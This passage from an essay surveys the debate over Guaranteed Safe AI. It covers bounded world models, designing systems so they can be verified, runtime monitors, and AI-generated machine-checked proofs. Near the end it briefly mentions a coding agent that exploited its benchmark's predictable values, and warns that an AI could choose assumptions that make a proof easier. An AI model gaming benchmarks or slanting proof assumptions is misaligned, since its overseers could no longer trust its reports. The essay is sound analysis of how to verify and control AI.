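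### Designing systems for proof

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can predict that a car will brake at between 4 and 8 m/s², rather than at exactly 8 m/s². A proof that covers the whole range holds on both wet and dry roads. The model therefore doesn't have to be a perfect simulation, but its range has to include the worst road the car will meet. Ice might allow only 1 m/s², and a car moving at 20 m/s would then need 200 m to stop.

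Ammann applies the same idea to viruses. Researchers could check whether any of a virus's proteins could get it through the membrane of a human cell, and reject the sequence unless they can rule this out. This is far more manageable than simulating the trillions of cells in a body, though still beyond current capabilities. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it addresses only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another, in which people insert harmful DNA directly into cells.

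In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro offers a simpler solution. A biosafety board would approve a list of safe sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. Engineers can specify this requirement precisely. It is also narrower than the 2023 paper's description of designs as "provably safe for humans", because the board now judges which sequences are safe.

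Omohundro argues more generally that engineers can design new systems that are simple enough to verify, rather than trying to verify whatever already exists. Chip designers do this by following rules that make a circuit's behaviour predictable, and running the shuttle bus on its own track applies the same idea. Designing for verification is the best reply to Dickson, but it works only where people control enough of the environment, which they don't on a city street that anyone can enter.

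Ammann accepts such limits. The approach suits well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains, but Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. A commenter, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, objects that advocates cite the dangers of general AI when asked why the approach matters, but retreat to closed domains when asked whether it is feasible. The objection has some force. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, particularly in securing infrastructure, would reduce the harm a dangerous AI could do. This is plausible, but it is a much smaller claim than having found the only path to controllable AI.

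The same critic calls the proposals "vaporware", which was hard to dispute in early 2025, when advocates themselves said there were no compelling demonstrations. Bloomfield and Rushby also call the framework "speculative". The critic further says that runtime monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That criticism is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the model and the monitor checks whether the model still holds.

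### What cheap proofs change

Both sides expected AI to get better at proving theorems. Ammann reported that success rates on one formal mathematics benchmark had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By late 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs far too long for any person to read. Tegmark and Omohundro were right that this would happen soon and that people could trust such proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them.

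This removes much of the work of proving claim 3 for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort" by people. If AI can do similar work with little human effort, engineers could verify a guard's decision module, its fallback and the operating system beneath them, and repeat the proofs after every update. AI can also help with the deductive part of claim 4, for example by finding barrier functions.

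Better provers may help less with large neural networks. If a network sometimes makes a certain mistake, no prover can prove that it never does, and even a true claim may have no proof of manageable length. Ammann agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that reasoning directly about the weights of large models is intractable, so the framework checks their outputs instead.

Deciding what to prove remains difficult. A mathematical conjecture usually fits on a page, and mathematicians agree on what it means, so the hard part is finding the proof. For a car or an AI agent, much of the difficulty is writing a statement that captures what people need. The vancomycin theorem had a machine-checked proof, but its formula left out the drug already in a patient's blood, and a different proof of the same theorem would not fix that.

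Dickson predicted that AI would help more with proofs than with models and specifications. Ammann expects it to help with those too, by drafting models and pointing out surprising consequences for experts to review. That could catch some forgotten assumptions, such as the one about Ariane 5's trajectory. But while a small program can check a proof so that people don't have to read it, no such program can check whether a world model is true. If AI writes a million-line model, experts will have to audit it and compare it with measurements. They should also be wary if the same AI writes both the model and the proof, because it could choose assumptions that make the proof easier, much as the coding agent exploited its benchmark's predictable values.

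Proofs that are easy to produce will probably help soonest in computer security, where much of the environment is software. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. AI may soon make it practical to prove this for many more systems. Such a proof would rule out break-ins that exploit a bug in the login software, but not those that use a stolen password.
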